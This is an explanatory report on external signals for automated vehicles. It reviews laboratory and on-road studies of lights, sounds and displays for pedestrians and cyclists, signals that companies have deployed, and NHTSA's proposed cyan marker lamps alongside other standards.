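In a study by Haimerl and colleagues that Xu and colleagues review, people with and without intellectual disabilities rated sound alone below a visual signal with or without sound. Wheelchair users sit lower, so people standing in front of them can block their view of a car. Al-Taie describes a virtual-reality study in which Asha and colleagues repeated the car's signal on the wheelchair. This helped users decide faster, especially when the car was hard to see, and they trusted the message more when the car displayed it too. They also suggested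 a button on the wheelchair to tell the car they wanted to cross.

### Several channels and the noise they make

The argument for using several channels is that each one excludes some people. Light excludes blind people, sound excludes many deaf people, and vibration excludes anyone without a suitable device. A second channel can be essential for a few people even when experiments find no average benefit from adding sound to light, because the participants in those experiments could usually both see and hear.

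The main objection to sound is practical. Al-Taie left it out of the cyclists' signals because it could get lost in traffic noise and people might not know which car it came from. Sounds without words are also ambiguous. *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a video study in which some people heard a bell as a friendly invitation and others as an urgent warning.

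Their own experiment tested how background noise affected 25 hearing people and 11 who were deaf or hard of hearing. The quiet street averaged 58 decibels, and the loud one, with building work and a busy market, averaged 70. The yielding car always pulsed a cyan light and displayed "STOPPING" and then "STOPPED". In some trials it also played a bell or speech. Loud noise worsened the experience of crossing, and the bell and speech each improved it. That supports adding sound to a visual signal, but participants encountered only one yielding car at a time.

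Several cars playing messages at once would create much of the noise. When *N* equally loud sources sound together, the total level rises by 10 log₁₀ *N* decibels. Suppose five cars at the same distance each play a message that reaches the pedestrian at 64 decibels. The four messages the pedestrian does not need add up to 70 decibels (64 + 10 log₁₀ 4), which is as loud as the building work and market in the experiment and 6 decibels louder than the message the pedestrian needs. Raising the volume of every car equally leaves that difference unchanged and disturbs more residents. The problem is smaller if cars play messages only when they yield to someone, or if their messages do not overlap.

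Vibration adds no noise. Stephen Brewster, who worked on the Glasgow trials, suggests delivering it through the phones most cyclists already carry. But a phone needs a reliable connection to the right car, and participants in an earlier parking-garage experiment gave their lowest ratings to a design that relied partly on a vibrating phone.

Audible pedestrian crossings caused a similar dispute. In the United States, the American Council of the Blind campaigned for them, while the National Federation of the Blind long opposed installing them everywhere, partly because the sound could mask the traffic noise that blind people use to judge when to cross. Residents also complained about the sound. Much of the practical progress came from asking where a sound was needed and who would use it. The 2009 edition of the American manual on traffic signals called for studying places that blind pedestrians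 found difficult, considering requests, traffic and junction layout. It also tied the volume to the surrounding noise so that the sound would carry only a short way. American accessibility guidelines issued in 2023 went further, calling for audible signals wherever new pedestrian lights are installed.

Where two British crossings are close together, a bleep from one could lead someone to step out at the other, so engineers often fit a small cone under the push-button box instead. The cone turns when the green figure is lit, and only the person touching it feels the signal.

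This scheme is harder to apply to automated cars, because they move and an engineer cannot study every place where one might stop. A crossing's sound also comes from a fixed point, which can help a blind person find the kerb, whereas a car's sound only indicates where the car is. Designers could still restrict sound by user and place. For example, a car could speak when a blind pedestrian requests it through a phone, or stay silent at a junction that already has an audible crossing.

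## Do the laboratory findings hold on real streets?

The laboratory findings hold best when people already know what a signal means and are watching the vehicle. In ordinary traffic, many passers-by have missed the signal or assumed it was meant for someone else.

A typical laboratory experiment removes most of what could stop a signal from working. One pedestrian faces one vehicle, has nothing else to watch and knows that a signal may appear. Many participants also get an explanation of the signal and some practice. Participants cross or press a button because the experimenter asked them to, whereas someone on a street may be talking to a friend or running for a bus.

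The average time a signal saves on a street is roughly the share of people who notice it, times the share of those who understand it, times the saving for someone who does both. Suppose a light saves trained participants one second. If half of passers-by notice it and half of those understand it, the average saving is a quarter of a second. An experiment in which everyone sees and understands the light would show a saving of one second.

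Laboratory studies could also understate the benefit. A lamp may be easier to see on a real vehicle than in a headset, and people who met the same vehicles every day for a year would get far more practice than they do in a one-hour session.

Few researchers have checked whether the laboratory findings hold on real streets. De Winter and Dodou found in 2022 that most tests with real vehicles took place in car parks, indoors, on test tracks or on roads with restricted access. Tran and colleagues analysed 563 publications mainly about external signals. Only 10 dealt with on-road testing or places where automated vehicles already operate, and none of those appeared between 2020 and 2022.

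### Noticing a signal in traffic

*Multi-methods Research to Examine External HMI for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Cefkin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested a light strip in a busy urban area. The strip showed the vehicle's intentions, but according to de Winter and Dodou, pedestrians often did not notice it. In a 2018 Wizard-of-Oz study in real traffic, Shutko and colleagues found that pedestrians glanced at the vehicle no more often when it had a signal than when it had none.

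The glance result is ambiguous because people can see a flashing light without turning towards it, and a clear signal might reduce the need to look again. Still, together with the interviews by Cefkin and colleagues, it gives little reason to expect a light strip to attract attention on a busy street.

People noticed the signal much more often in a university car park in Chemnitz, Germany. Hensch, Neumann and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of a light-based communication approach as an external HMI*, drove a van with a cyan light bar on its roof past pedestrians who had not been told about the trial. The driver was either visible or hidden under a seat cover. A steady light meant that the van was driving itself, a flashing light meant that it was approaching, and a sweeping light meant that a pedestrian could cross.

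Of the 173 people interviewed, 89% said they had noticed the light. The method may partly explain the contrast with the urban trial, because interviewers approached people as soon as the van had come into view and asked directly whether they had noticed the light on its roof. A car park also has fewer distractions than a busy street.

Hensch and colleagues also used a less leading measure, timing with cameras in the van how long pedestrians' heads were turned towards it. The 389 pedestrians who looked at the van for part of the time looked longer when the light flashed or swept than when it was off, but a steady light made no difference. Automation marker lamps normally glow steadily, so people may notice them only if they are already looking at the vehicle.

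Most people had seen the light, but 86% did not think it was addressed to them. When asked what it meant, 38% had no idea, 22% took it for a warning and 16% thought of the police. Only 10 of 137 people thought it identified an automated vehicle, though just one of the three patterns was meant to convey this. Some of those who thought the light was not for them may have been right, since 17% said they had not interacted with the van.

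Brief changes are especially easy to miss when two vehicles are signalling. Rossi-Alvarez, Klauer and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Highly Automated Vehicle (HAV) External Communication on Vulnerable Road User*, found that participants often concentrated on the vehicle that seemed riskier and missed a short "Ready" pattern while turning their heads. A signal that continued until the vehicle had moved off would be harder to miss.

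*Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a real automated vehicle over three sunny days in Japan. Participants reported that strong sunlight made the light strip hard to see, which left them uncertain and confused. Simulated sunlight on a virtual street may not have this effect.

### Liking a signal

People can like the idea of a signal without having noticed the signal itself. Most of the people Cefkin and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of an external signal, and said they would pay more attention to one if they were more used to it. In Chemnitz, people rated the general idea of light signals on automated vehicles 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness, but rated the lights they had just seen only 4.0 for usefulness and 3.2 for ease of understanding.

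The lights in Chemnitz also did not significantly change how safe people felt, whereas a visible driver made them feel slightly safer. Asking people only whether such lights would be useful would not have revealed either result.

In the longest of these trials, a 2021 study described by De Winter and Dodou, Monzel and colleagues fitted front brake lamps to 102 vehicles at an airport for three and a half months. In questionnaires and interviews, 197 staff rated how often they had positive and negative experiences with the lamps, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). The averages were 3.35 for positive experiences and 1.99 for negative ones.

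This is a moderately good result, and it comes from people who had time to get used to the vehicles. But airport staff work among the same vehicles every day, while a pedestrian in a city might meet one with a lamp only occasionally. The ratings also do not measure whether staff crossed sooner or more safely.

Forke and colleagues (2021) asked 30 people about an automated shuttle that drove in mixed traffic and signalled its intentions and its awareness of other road users. Seventeen called the signal necessary, eight called it helpful but not necessary, and five called it unnecessary. Sixteen said it made the shuttle easier to understand or predict, and 14 said it made no difference. At least one person therefore called the signal necessary but did not say it made the shuttle easier to understand or predict.

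### Crossing in front of a real vehicle

The best evidence on behaviour comes from closed or controlled sites where participants walked across the road. In *Go Ahead, Please!* (2022), Loew and colleagues used a human-driven vehicle that participants believed was automated. Participants started crossing significantly earlier when a slowly pulsing light band showed that the vehicle would yield than when there was no signal.

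Faas and colleagues (2020) tested a vehicle that approached an intersection without traffic lights at 30 km/h, started braking 25 m away and stopped 7 m from the participant. People felt safer and trusted the vehicle more when it had a signal. On average, they started crossing earliest with a light that showed both driving mode and intention, and latest with no signal, but these differences in timing were not statistically significant.

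The richest version of that signal also followed pedestrians with a light as they crossed. Pedestrians who saw it tended to take longer to cross, and interviews suggested that the light drew too much attention. A signal that acknowledges pedestrians can therefore distract them once they start walking.

Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, measured the effect more precisely on a closed test track in Braunschweig, Germany. A van with a hidden driver approached 43 participants at 30 km/h and stopped 7.5 m away. It braked either gently from 27.5 m or harder from 20 m. A cyan light band under the windscreen either stayed off, glowed steadily to show that the van was automated, or began to pulse at 27.5 m to show that it would yield. A laser sensor recorded when each person set off.

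When the band pulsed, people started crossing an average of 1.52 seconds after the van began to brake, compared with 2.50 seconds with no signal. The steady band did not get people crossing any sooner (2.66 seconds). It also made them feel slightly less safe about the van's behaviour than no signal did, probably because they had learnt to expect pulsing from a van that was going to stop.

The published times start when braking begins, which makes the two kinds of braking hard to compare. At 30 km/h, the van took 0.9 seconds to travel from 27.5 m to 20 m. Adding this to the times for late braking means all four averages are measured from the moment the van was at 27.5 m.

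| Signal | Timing starts | Braking from 27.5 m | Braking from 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | When the van brakes | 3.06 s | 1.94 s |
| Pulsing band | When the van brakes | 1.96 s | 1.08 s |
| None | When the van is 27.5 m away | 3.06 s | 2.84 s |
| Pulsing band | When the van is 27.5 m away | 1.96 s | 1.98 s |

People set off about two seconds after the band began pulsing, whether the van braked at once or 0.9 seconds later, so they seem to have responded mainly to the light. When the van braked late, seven of the 43 started walking before it began to slow down. This did them no harm because the light was always accurate.

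Lau and colleagues confirmed with a real vehicle that a yielding light can save pedestrians about a second, and that some people will rely on it before the vehicle's motion supports the signal. But unlike typical passers-by, the participants had been taught both states of the light band, had practised with them, and had been asked to cross as soon as they recognised that the van was yielding. They also wore ear muffs, which may have made the light more useful because they could not hear the electric motor slowing down.

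Training may explain more of the disagreement between studies than whether they used a real or simulated vehicle. Lau and colleagues describe a 2020 simulator study for the European project interACT in which the type of signal did not affect when pedestrians started crossing, but explaining the signals made them start earlier.

A vehicle's motion still matters on a real road. With the pulsing band, participants in Braunschweig trusted the van more when it braked early and gently (5.8 out of 7) than when it braked late (5.2). This fits the crosswalk study by Izquierdo and colleagues, in which a signal was effective when combined with gentle braking. Earlier work by Dey and colleagues on conflicts between signals and motion also used a real car, but its participants only indicated their willingness to cross.

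Gui and colleagues had 20 people cross a coned-off area in front of a vehicle that drove itself at no more than 20 km/h. The vehicle displayed a red and green light strip, animated eyes or no signal, and it either stopped or drove past. The signals had no significant effect on when people crossed (p = 0.52), but participants rated them fairly helpful, at 3.8 out of 5.

That null result is weak evidence against signals. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether AI models could imitate the participants, so their test pooled the 20 people with 20 simulated ones. Even the vehicle's stopping or not stopping had an overall effect just short of significance (p = 0.0502). A test that can barely detect the difference between a stopping car and a passing one is unlikely to detect the smaller effect of a light.

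### Several displays on a campus shuttle

*The Effectiveness of eHMI Displays on Pedestrian–Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (Alhawiti, Kwigizile and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest benefit for an expressive design on a real vehicle. On a street at Western Michigan University, 31 participants, alone or beside two other pedestrians, watched a small shuttle approach. The displays included a flashing green light, the same light with a robot symbol, and both of these with a countdown of the time left to cross. Participants raised a hand when they felt willing to cross but did not step into the road.

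The table shows the share of participants who raised a hand when other pedestrians were present. Fourteen of the 31 returned three weeks later, and the last two columns compare their answers in the two sessions.

| Display | All 31, first session | The 14 who returned, first session | The same 14, three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Green light | 19% | 21% | 29% |
| Green light and robot | 32% | 29% | 57% |
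| Green light, robot and countdown | 65% | 71% | 100% |

Adding information made people more willing to cross, especially if they had seen the displays before. With the full display, 87% of participants were willing to cross when they were alone with the shuttle, but the presence of two other people weakened the display's effect.

But the baseline, in which only two of the 31 participants were willing to cross without a display, is hard to believe of a real street. The shuttle travelled at about 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace, and its display came on 40 m away, about 22 seconds before it could reach the participant. Someone walking normally needs about 2.5 seconds to cross a lane, so most pedestrians would probably cross. Participants knew they were evaluating displays and had been told to focus on them, so many may have taken a blank screen as a reason to wait.

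When other pedestrians were present, response times averaged 15.6 seconds without a display and 9.1 seconds with the full one. Only people who raised a hand could have a response time, so the 15.6-second average seems to come from just two people. The shuttle must also stay stopped until the countdown reaches zero, and nobody tested what happens to someone who is still in the road at that point.

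### Why no one has calculated an average effect

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Tran and colleagues judged this infeasible because the measures were inconsistent, the settings ranged from virtual reality to open roads, and some studies left out effect sizes or reported only what people said.

The two most detailed trials above show the difficulty because they timed different intervals. Lau and colleagues timed people from the start of braking until they walked past a line at the roadside, and found a saving of 1.0 second. Alhawiti and colleagues timed people from their first look at the shuttle until they raised a hand, and found that the full display saved 6.5 seconds. Their average of almost 4 seconds describes neither trial and would not be a sensible forecast for a real street.

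The usual remedy is to divide each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between people. This gives a number without units:

*d* = (average without signal − average with signal) / standard deviation

In Braunschweig, the standard deviation of starting times was about 0.8 seconds, so the saving of 0.98 seconds gave a *d* of about 1.2, which counts as a very large effect. But the times varied little partly because everyone stood in the same place, watched the same van and had the same task. On a street where starting times had a standard deviation of 3 seconds, the same saving would give a *d* of only 0.3. Comparing *d* between laboratory and street can therefore be misleading, because it depends on how much the times vary in each setting as well as on the time saved.

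Researchers also measure different things in different settings. Reviews that Tran and colleagues compared found that the most convincing evidence comes from laboratory studies, which measure reaction time and accuracy, while studies of prototypes in real traffic often rely on ratings. Comparing the pooled results of each group would therefore mean comparing how people act in a laboratory with what people on a street say they like.

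### A trial that could answer the question

Robotaxis in service encounter far more pedestrians than any experiment can. Tran and colleagues mention studies in which other road users honked at automated vehicles in public use or deliberately obstructed them. Such observations help show how people treat driverless vehicles, but they cannot isolate the effect of a signal unless similar vehicles also drive without it. Comparing a company that uses signals with one that does not would not isolate the effect either, because their vehicles also differ in driving style and in the streets they use.

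A fleet operator could test whether the laboratory findings hold on real streets by randomly assigning signals to districts. Vehicles in some districts would have no yielding signal, those in others a plain light, and those in the rest a richer display. All would use the same braking software. Each district would keep its signal for several months so that residents had time to learn it, and then the districts would swap signals. The vehicles' sensors could record when people start to cross and how much time they leave before the nearest vehicle would reach them, including vehicles from outside the fleet.

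Researchers would interview some pedestrians only after they had crossed, starting with an open question about what they had seen. The study would then record whether these pedestrians noticed the signal, whether they liked it and how they behaved, all for the same encounters. A virtual-reality experiment with the same signals, braking and timing would then show directly how much larger the signals' effects are in the laboratory than on the street.

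To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 16*σ*²/*δ*² encounters in each group, where *σ* is the outcome's standard deviation. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 2 seconds for starting times and the equivalent formula for unsafe steps.

| Effect to detect | Encounters needed in each group |
|---|---|
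| People start 1 second earlier | About 60 |
| People start 0.25 seconds earlier | About 1,000 |
| Unsafe steps rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000 encounters | About 23,500 |

The number of encounters needed would be higher in practice, because encounters at the same crossing tend to resemble one another. Even so, 100 vehicles that each yielded to 20 pedestrians a day would produce 70,000 encounters in five weeks. A test-track study with a few dozen participants can detect a one-second saving, but only a trial on this scale could show whether a signal doubles the rate of a rare and dangerous mistake.

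Experimenters have shown false yielding signals in simulators, but doing so on a public street would be unethical. The operator would instead have to report every case where a vehicle signalled that it would yield and then did not, and what the pedestrian did next.

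## Which signals have companies fitted, and which do the rules allow?

Automated vehicles on public roads signal much less than the concept cars of the 2010s did. The main exception is Waymo's roof display. National regulators have concentrated on one signal, the automation marker lamp, which shows that the automated system is driving but not whether the vehicle is about to stop.

### What the vehicles show

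Tran and colleagues searched the websites and press coverage of 47 companies and found ten passenger vehicles in service or on trial whose signalling they could describe. Several had no special signal. The table summarises the main examples, along with Mercedes-Benz's lamps.

| Company | What people outside see or hear | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Identifiers and symbols on the roof, several sounds | Expressive |
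| Drive.ai and Navya | Text, symbols and emoji, sometimes with sound | Expressive |
| Zoox | Coloured lights and ordinary indicators | Minimalist |
| Mercedes-Benz | Turquoise lamps while the system drives | Minimalist |
| WeRide | An ordinary horn | No special signal |
| Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai | Mainly the vehicle's motion | No special signal |

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, first used an external signal to help riders find their car. In 2020 it introduced a dome of LEDs on the roof that displayed an identifier, such as the rider's initials. By 2023 the dome also showed yellow and green symbols to warn of a pedestrian crossing or of passengers getting in or out, and messages telling cyclists that a door was about to open. By then Waymo had also added sounds for communicating with emergency crews, and in 2025 it added legally required reversing beeps. A separate high-pitched melody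 helps riders with low vision locate the car.

The door warning gives information that motion cues can't. A car braking for a pedestrian already shows much of what it will do, but a parked car's position does not show a cyclist that a passenger is about to get out. A cyclist riding at 15 km/h who is warned two seconds before the door opens has about 8 m to stop or move out. The message is also fairly easy to get right, because the car ends the trip and does not have to predict what a stranger will do.

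The crossing symbol can help a driver waiting behind the car, who may not be able to see the person in front of it, but it is easier to misread. In experiments that put a walking figure on a car's grille, the figure meant that the viewer could cross. A pedestrian at the kerb might read Waymo's symbol the same way, although it warns that someone else is crossing. A symbol that only following traffic can see would avoid this confusion, and Tran and colleagues report that company patents increasingly describe messages aimed at a particular audience from a particular part of the vehicle.

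Drive.ai and Navya, a French maker of driverless shuttles, experimented with the wordiest displays. Drive.ai also worked on a horn that would sound more socially appropriate and change with the situation. Drive.ai was about to close when Apple bought it in 2019. Its four-screen vans disappeared for business reasons, so their disappearance isn't evidence of whether pedestrians understood the screens.

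Amazon-owned Zoox chose coloured lights and familiar indicators for its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency, has decided to let Zoox deploy its robotaxis commercially, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Passengers cannot drive the vehicle, so a pedestrian has no reason to seek eye contact with someone sitting inside.

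Mercedes-Benz's lamps are for a different kind of vehicle, one that still needs someone in the driver's seat. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3, the system drives and the person in the driver's seat may look away, but must take over when prompted. At Level 4, nobody has to take over within a limited area or set of conditions, and at Level 5 nobody has to take over anywhere. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system, so a car that is driving itself can have someone in the driver's seat who is looking away, and from outside it looks much like a car with an inattentive driver.

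Mercedes puts its turquoise lamps in the front and rear lights and the door mirrors, according to Carlist's *Why Automakers Should Adopt Mercedes’ Self-Driving Marker Lights*. The company received permits to test them in California and to use them on 2026 production models in Nevada. According to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, the tests in these two states took place between 2023 and 2025.

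Tran and colleagues found no publicly documented, widely used external signals on Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai robotaxis in China. These vehicles communicate mainly through their motion. WeRide uses a conventional horn, in line with local traffic culture. That may be sensible where drivers routinely honk to announce themselves, but the same sound could seem aggressive elsewhere.

At least one Chinese company uses lamps. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society describes a photograph of a Level 4 robotaxi with lamps similar in colour to Mercedes-Benz's. It was unclear whether the lamps stayed lit when a human was driving. If they did, they would identify the type of vehicle rather than who was in control, and a pedestrian could not tell by looking which meaning was intended.

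Small delivery robots are often more expressive than cars. Kiwibot and Serve Robotics have given their robots eyes, emoji or displays, while Coco makes its robots noticeable with lights, flags and operating sounds. A lightweight robot moving at walking pace does much less damage than a car if someone misreads its expression, so designers have more freedom to make it charming.

### How the options narrow

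Tran and colleagues report that research and concept designs explore many signals, companies put fewer on the road, and regulators write only a small set into rules. Their collection included 29 concept designs for passenger cars. Audi proposed a laser that spelled "Stop!" on the road, Toyota gave its e-Palette shuttle eye-like headlamps, and Volvo's 360c combined visual cues with directional sound. Other concepts displayed passengers' names, the weather or advertising. Deployed cars mostly use lamps, roof or body displays and sound, and rules written specifically for automated vehicles mainly cover lamps that show driving mode.

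This pattern is real, but it does not prove that the surviving signals work best. Companies, unlike researchers, have to build hardware that is robust, affordable and legal. A projection that looks good in a headset may be invisible in sunlight, as happened with the projectors intended for cyclists. Some designs also disappeared because the company behind them ceased to exist.

The counts can also exaggerate the narrowing. Carmakers can show concepts without intending to sell them, so the 29 concepts and ten deployments are not earlier and later stages of the same products. Waymo widened its range of signals, adding symbols and sounds as its service grew. Running vehicles on real streets evidently revealed needs that an identifier for riders could not meet, such as warning cyclists about doors.

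Patents suggest other needs that may arise. The seven that Tran and colleagues identified fall into three periods. Google's basic scheme for notifying pedestrians dates from the first, 2013 to 2015. Uber, Lyft and Nissan followed in 2017 and 2018 with richer systems, some of which would adapt their displays to the viewer's position. The patents from 2021 to 2023 address practical problems of operating a fleet. Cruise's, for example, would help riders avoid getting into the wrong car, and Apple's covers a filter that makes an outside display easier to see.

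Regulators have their own reason to start with a marker lamp, because it is much easier to write a test for one than for a yielding light. Unlike a yielding light, a marker lamp gives a message that is true for everyone who sees it and requires no prediction about other people. A yielding light does, however, have more effect on when pedestrians cross.

### The American proposal

On 23 October 2026, NHTSA proposed adding marker lamps to Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 108, the American rule on vehicle lights and reflectors. The notice is titled "Modernization of FMVSS No. 108 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles" (ADS stands for automated driving system), according to PRIA's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels*. The table summarises the main requirements Potter describes.

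| Feature | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|
| Installation | Optional |
| Appearance | Steady cyan, with all lamps switching on and off together |
| Number | One or two at the front, at the rear and on each side, so four to eight in total |
| Height | At least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground |
| Position | Visually separate from other lights; a single front or rear lamp on the centreline, or a pair at equal height with even spacing |
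| On | Only while the system is driving and nobody has to watch the road |
| Off | As soon as a person has to watch the road again |

All the lamps come on when a driver turns on a Level 3 system, for example to read in a traffic jam. They all go off if the driver has to start watching the road again, even if the system is still steering and braking. They also stay off in a car with only a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision. In a robotaxi that never needs a human to monitor it, they would be on for the whole of every driverless trip.

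*Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) explains that automated trucks could use the lamps too. On a motorway, most of the people who see them would be drivers, who may want to know why a truck is leaving a large gap or is slow to change lanes.

Many experiments on yielding lights used cyan bands that pulsed or swept when the car was about to stop. The draft requires marker lamps to glow steadily, so such a band could not serve as one, and Potter reports that manufacturers could not add further cyan lamps along the body. The draft would therefore reserve cyan for showing that the system is driving, and a manufacturer that also wanted a yielding light would probably need another colour.

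If cyan meant both "driving itself" and "stopping for you", a pedestrian would have to tell a steady glow from a slow pulse at a distance. Reserving the colour for one meaning avoids this problem, but the alternatives for the other signal are limited. Tran and colleagues note that FMVSS 108 and its Canadian counterpart already restrict the colours, positions, brightness and switching patterns of exterior lamps. American passenger cars have for decades used only red brake lights, amber indicators and white headlamps, according to Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026).

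NHTSA's two main reasons for the lamps are that they would help police and other road users tell self-driving vehicles from human-driven ones, and that a common standard would prevent a mix of designs that might confuse or distract people. The second reason fits the laboratory evidence that people have to learn what a plain light means.

The agency has not quantified the safety benefits. It considers the available information insufficient to require the lamps on all automated vehicles and expects an optional rule to add no regulatory costs, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026). *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars* (O'Neill, 2026) calls this an "if equipped" standard, meaning that manufacturers can leave the lamps out but must follow the specification if they fit them.

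The optional rule also fits the wider project's aim of removing requirements that make little sense without a human driver. NHTSA had already announced that it would revise FMVSS 108 and the standards on gear selection and windscreen wiping for automated vehicles without manual controls. In June 2026 it proposed letting manufacturers leave out the brake pedal in vehicles that only an automated system can drive. The October notice would apply some requirements for controlling indicators, hazard lights and headlamp beams only to vehicles with manual controls.

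When only some manufacturers fit a standard marker lamp, a car without a lit lamp may still be driving itself. Suppose 10 of every 100 cars on a street are driving themselves and half of those have lamps. Five of the 95 unlit cars are then automated, so a pedestrian who assumes that an unlit car has a human driver will usually be right. If 60 of every 100 cars were automated and still only half of those had lamps, the assumption would be wrong for 30 of the 70 unlit cars. The absence of a lit lamp becomes a less reliable sign of a human driver as automation spreads, unless most manufacturers fit the lamp.

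NHTSA scheduled the notice for publication in the Federal Register on 26 October, with comments due by 25 November. Claims Journal points out that the agency often takes several months or more to finalise such proposals, so a final rule is unlikely before 2027, and the lamps have no federal specification until then.

### Rules and standards elsewhere

Few countries have written rules about how automated vehicles should signal. The table separates binding law from drafts and voluntary documents, because articles about external signals often call all of them "standards".

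| Document | Status | Relevance to external signals |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's legal instrument for trials | In force | Lets the authorities impose signalling requirements on trials |
| China's marker-lamp standard | Draft | Proposes specifications for marker lamps |
| UN Regulation 149 | In force where countries apply it | Allows only white symbols in road projections |
| SAE J3134 | Voluntary | Recommends turquoise marker lamps |
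| ISO/PAS 23735:2025 | Voluntary | Guides the design of external visual signals |

Tran and colleagues found only one country, Singapore, with an enacted legal instrument specifically for automated vehicles. It governs trials and allows the authorities to impose signalling requirements, so they can require different signals from a slow shuttle and a robotaxi. Unlike a national specification for every vehicle, it does not create a common signal for pedestrians to learn.

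China has published a draft national standard for marker lamps. Tran and colleagues reported in April 2026 that it was not yet final, and in October Potter still described the country as studying the idea. If China and the United States both adopt steady cyan lamps, manufacturers could sell the same design in two of the largest car markets. If China instead allowed its lamps to flash or to stay on under human supervision, visitors would have to learn that the same colour meant something different there.

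Two United Nations bodies deal with external signals. The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, known as WP.1, covers how people and vehicles behave in traffic. Stanford CIS quotes its recommendation that systems at Levels 4 and 5 communicate their status and intention "in a clear, effective and consistent way". A marker lamp does not convey intention. WP.29, which has specialist groups on automated vehicles and on lighting, writes technical regulations for vehicles and was still considering external signals.

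Regulation 149 already restricts expressive designs by allowing vehicles to project only white symbols onto the road, though it does not specify the shapes. That rules out the green zebra crossing projected by a stopped car in one virtual-reality experiment, and the red and green areas tested on cyclists in another. A white zebra crossing would satisfy the colour limit, but the first experiment used colour to show people whether the far lane was safe. A designer limited to white would need to show that difference through shape or movement.

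A white stopping line would work better under the restriction because its position conveys the message, although most permanent road markings are also white.

SAE J3134 is a recommended practice from SAE, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. Companies do not have to follow it unless a law adopts it. NHTSA's draft draws on J3134 for its lamp specifications. The American proposal is an example of how a voluntary document can become law in stages, first through agreement among engineers, then as an optional federal specification, and perhaps later as a requirement. Another SAE document, J578, defines the exact shades allowed for each signal colour. Without such limits, companies could disagree about whether a shade is cyan or green.

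The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives broader guidance in ISO/PAS 23735:2025, which covers the design of visual signals from automated vehicles to other road users. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. Neither the ISO nor the SAE document requires manufacturers to add a lamp.

Rules written for other purposes also limit what designers can do. The American manual on traffic signals gives colours and symbols meanings that a car's display should not contradict. Some designers base letter size on an ISO standard for electronic displays, although its use for signs read from much farther away is contested. Another project, ISO 4448, covers delivery and service robots, which share the pavement with pedestrians and so raise different problems from a car approaching a crossing.

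### What a marker lamp achieves

The clearest use for a marker lamp is to show police that a person reading a phone in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car is not driving. If the car has lamps and they are off, that person should be watching the road. Police still have to know which models have the lamps, and someone could buy imitation cyan lamps to hide phone use while driving.

The lamp could also correct a misunderstanding about eye contact. Onkhar and colleagues found that a driver's gaze made people feel safer in front of a slowing car. In a self-driving car, the person in the driver's seat might glance at a pedestrian without controlling the braking. A pedestrian who noticed the lamp and knew what it meant would know not to take that glance as an acknowledgement.

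A marker lamp gives a pedestrian only indirect information about what the car will do next, and only if automated vehicles yield more or less often than human drivers do.

Suppose that human drivers yield at a certain crossing 30% of the time and automated vehicles 80% of the time, and that one vehicle in ten is automated. A pedestrian who can't tell them apart should expect 35% of vehicles to yield (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30%). If a lit marker lamp identifies the vehicle as automated, the estimate rises to 80%. One marked vehicle in five still drives on, and the lamp doesn't show which. If automated vehicles and human drivers yielded equally often, the lamp would not change the pedestrian's estimate.

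The experiments give little reason to expect pedestrians to cross sooner. The steady light band on the Braunschweig test track did not have that effect, and neither did the text identifying a car as automated in the videos by Lyu and colleagues.

In the German trial at a junction with traffic lights, people started crossing sooner in front of the automated-looking car. But few of them identified it as automated, so they could have been responding to its unusual appearance. Marker lamps could have more effect once the public has learnt what they mean, since automation has tended to affect behaviour more in studies that told participants about it beforehand.

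Tran and colleagues found that several reviews call for research on how recognisable automated vehicles should be. Roof sensors, stickers and a visible safety driver can each affect trust and behaviour, and could change how people respond to an external signal. A fair test of marker lamps would therefore have to keep the rest of the car's appearance the same.

Making automated vehicles recognisable could also encourage people to take advantage of them. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, argued in 2018 that crossing in front of traffic resembles a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way. A human driver might be distracted, drunk or aggressive, so a pedestrian hesitates. An automated vehicle that always brakes removes much of that uncertainty, and people could learn to step out without waiting.

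Let *W* be what a pedestrian gains by not waiting, *H* the harm if the vehicle hits them, and *p* the chance that it fails to stop. Stepping out seems worthwhile if *W* is greater than *p* × *H*. The marker lamp may lower the pedestrian's estimate of *p* without changing *W* or *H*. A pedestrian who believes that human drivers fail to stop once in 100 times and automated cars once in 10,000 will expect 100 times less harm from stepping out in front of an automated car.

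That estimate can be badly wrong at short distances. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 19 m to stop if it reacts in half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, the car will still be travelling at about 43 km/h when it reaches them, however cautious its software is. A person who has learnt from slow robotaxis that marked vehicles always stop could step out too close to a faster one. Repeated hard braking would also be unpleasant for passengers and could cause rear-end collisions.

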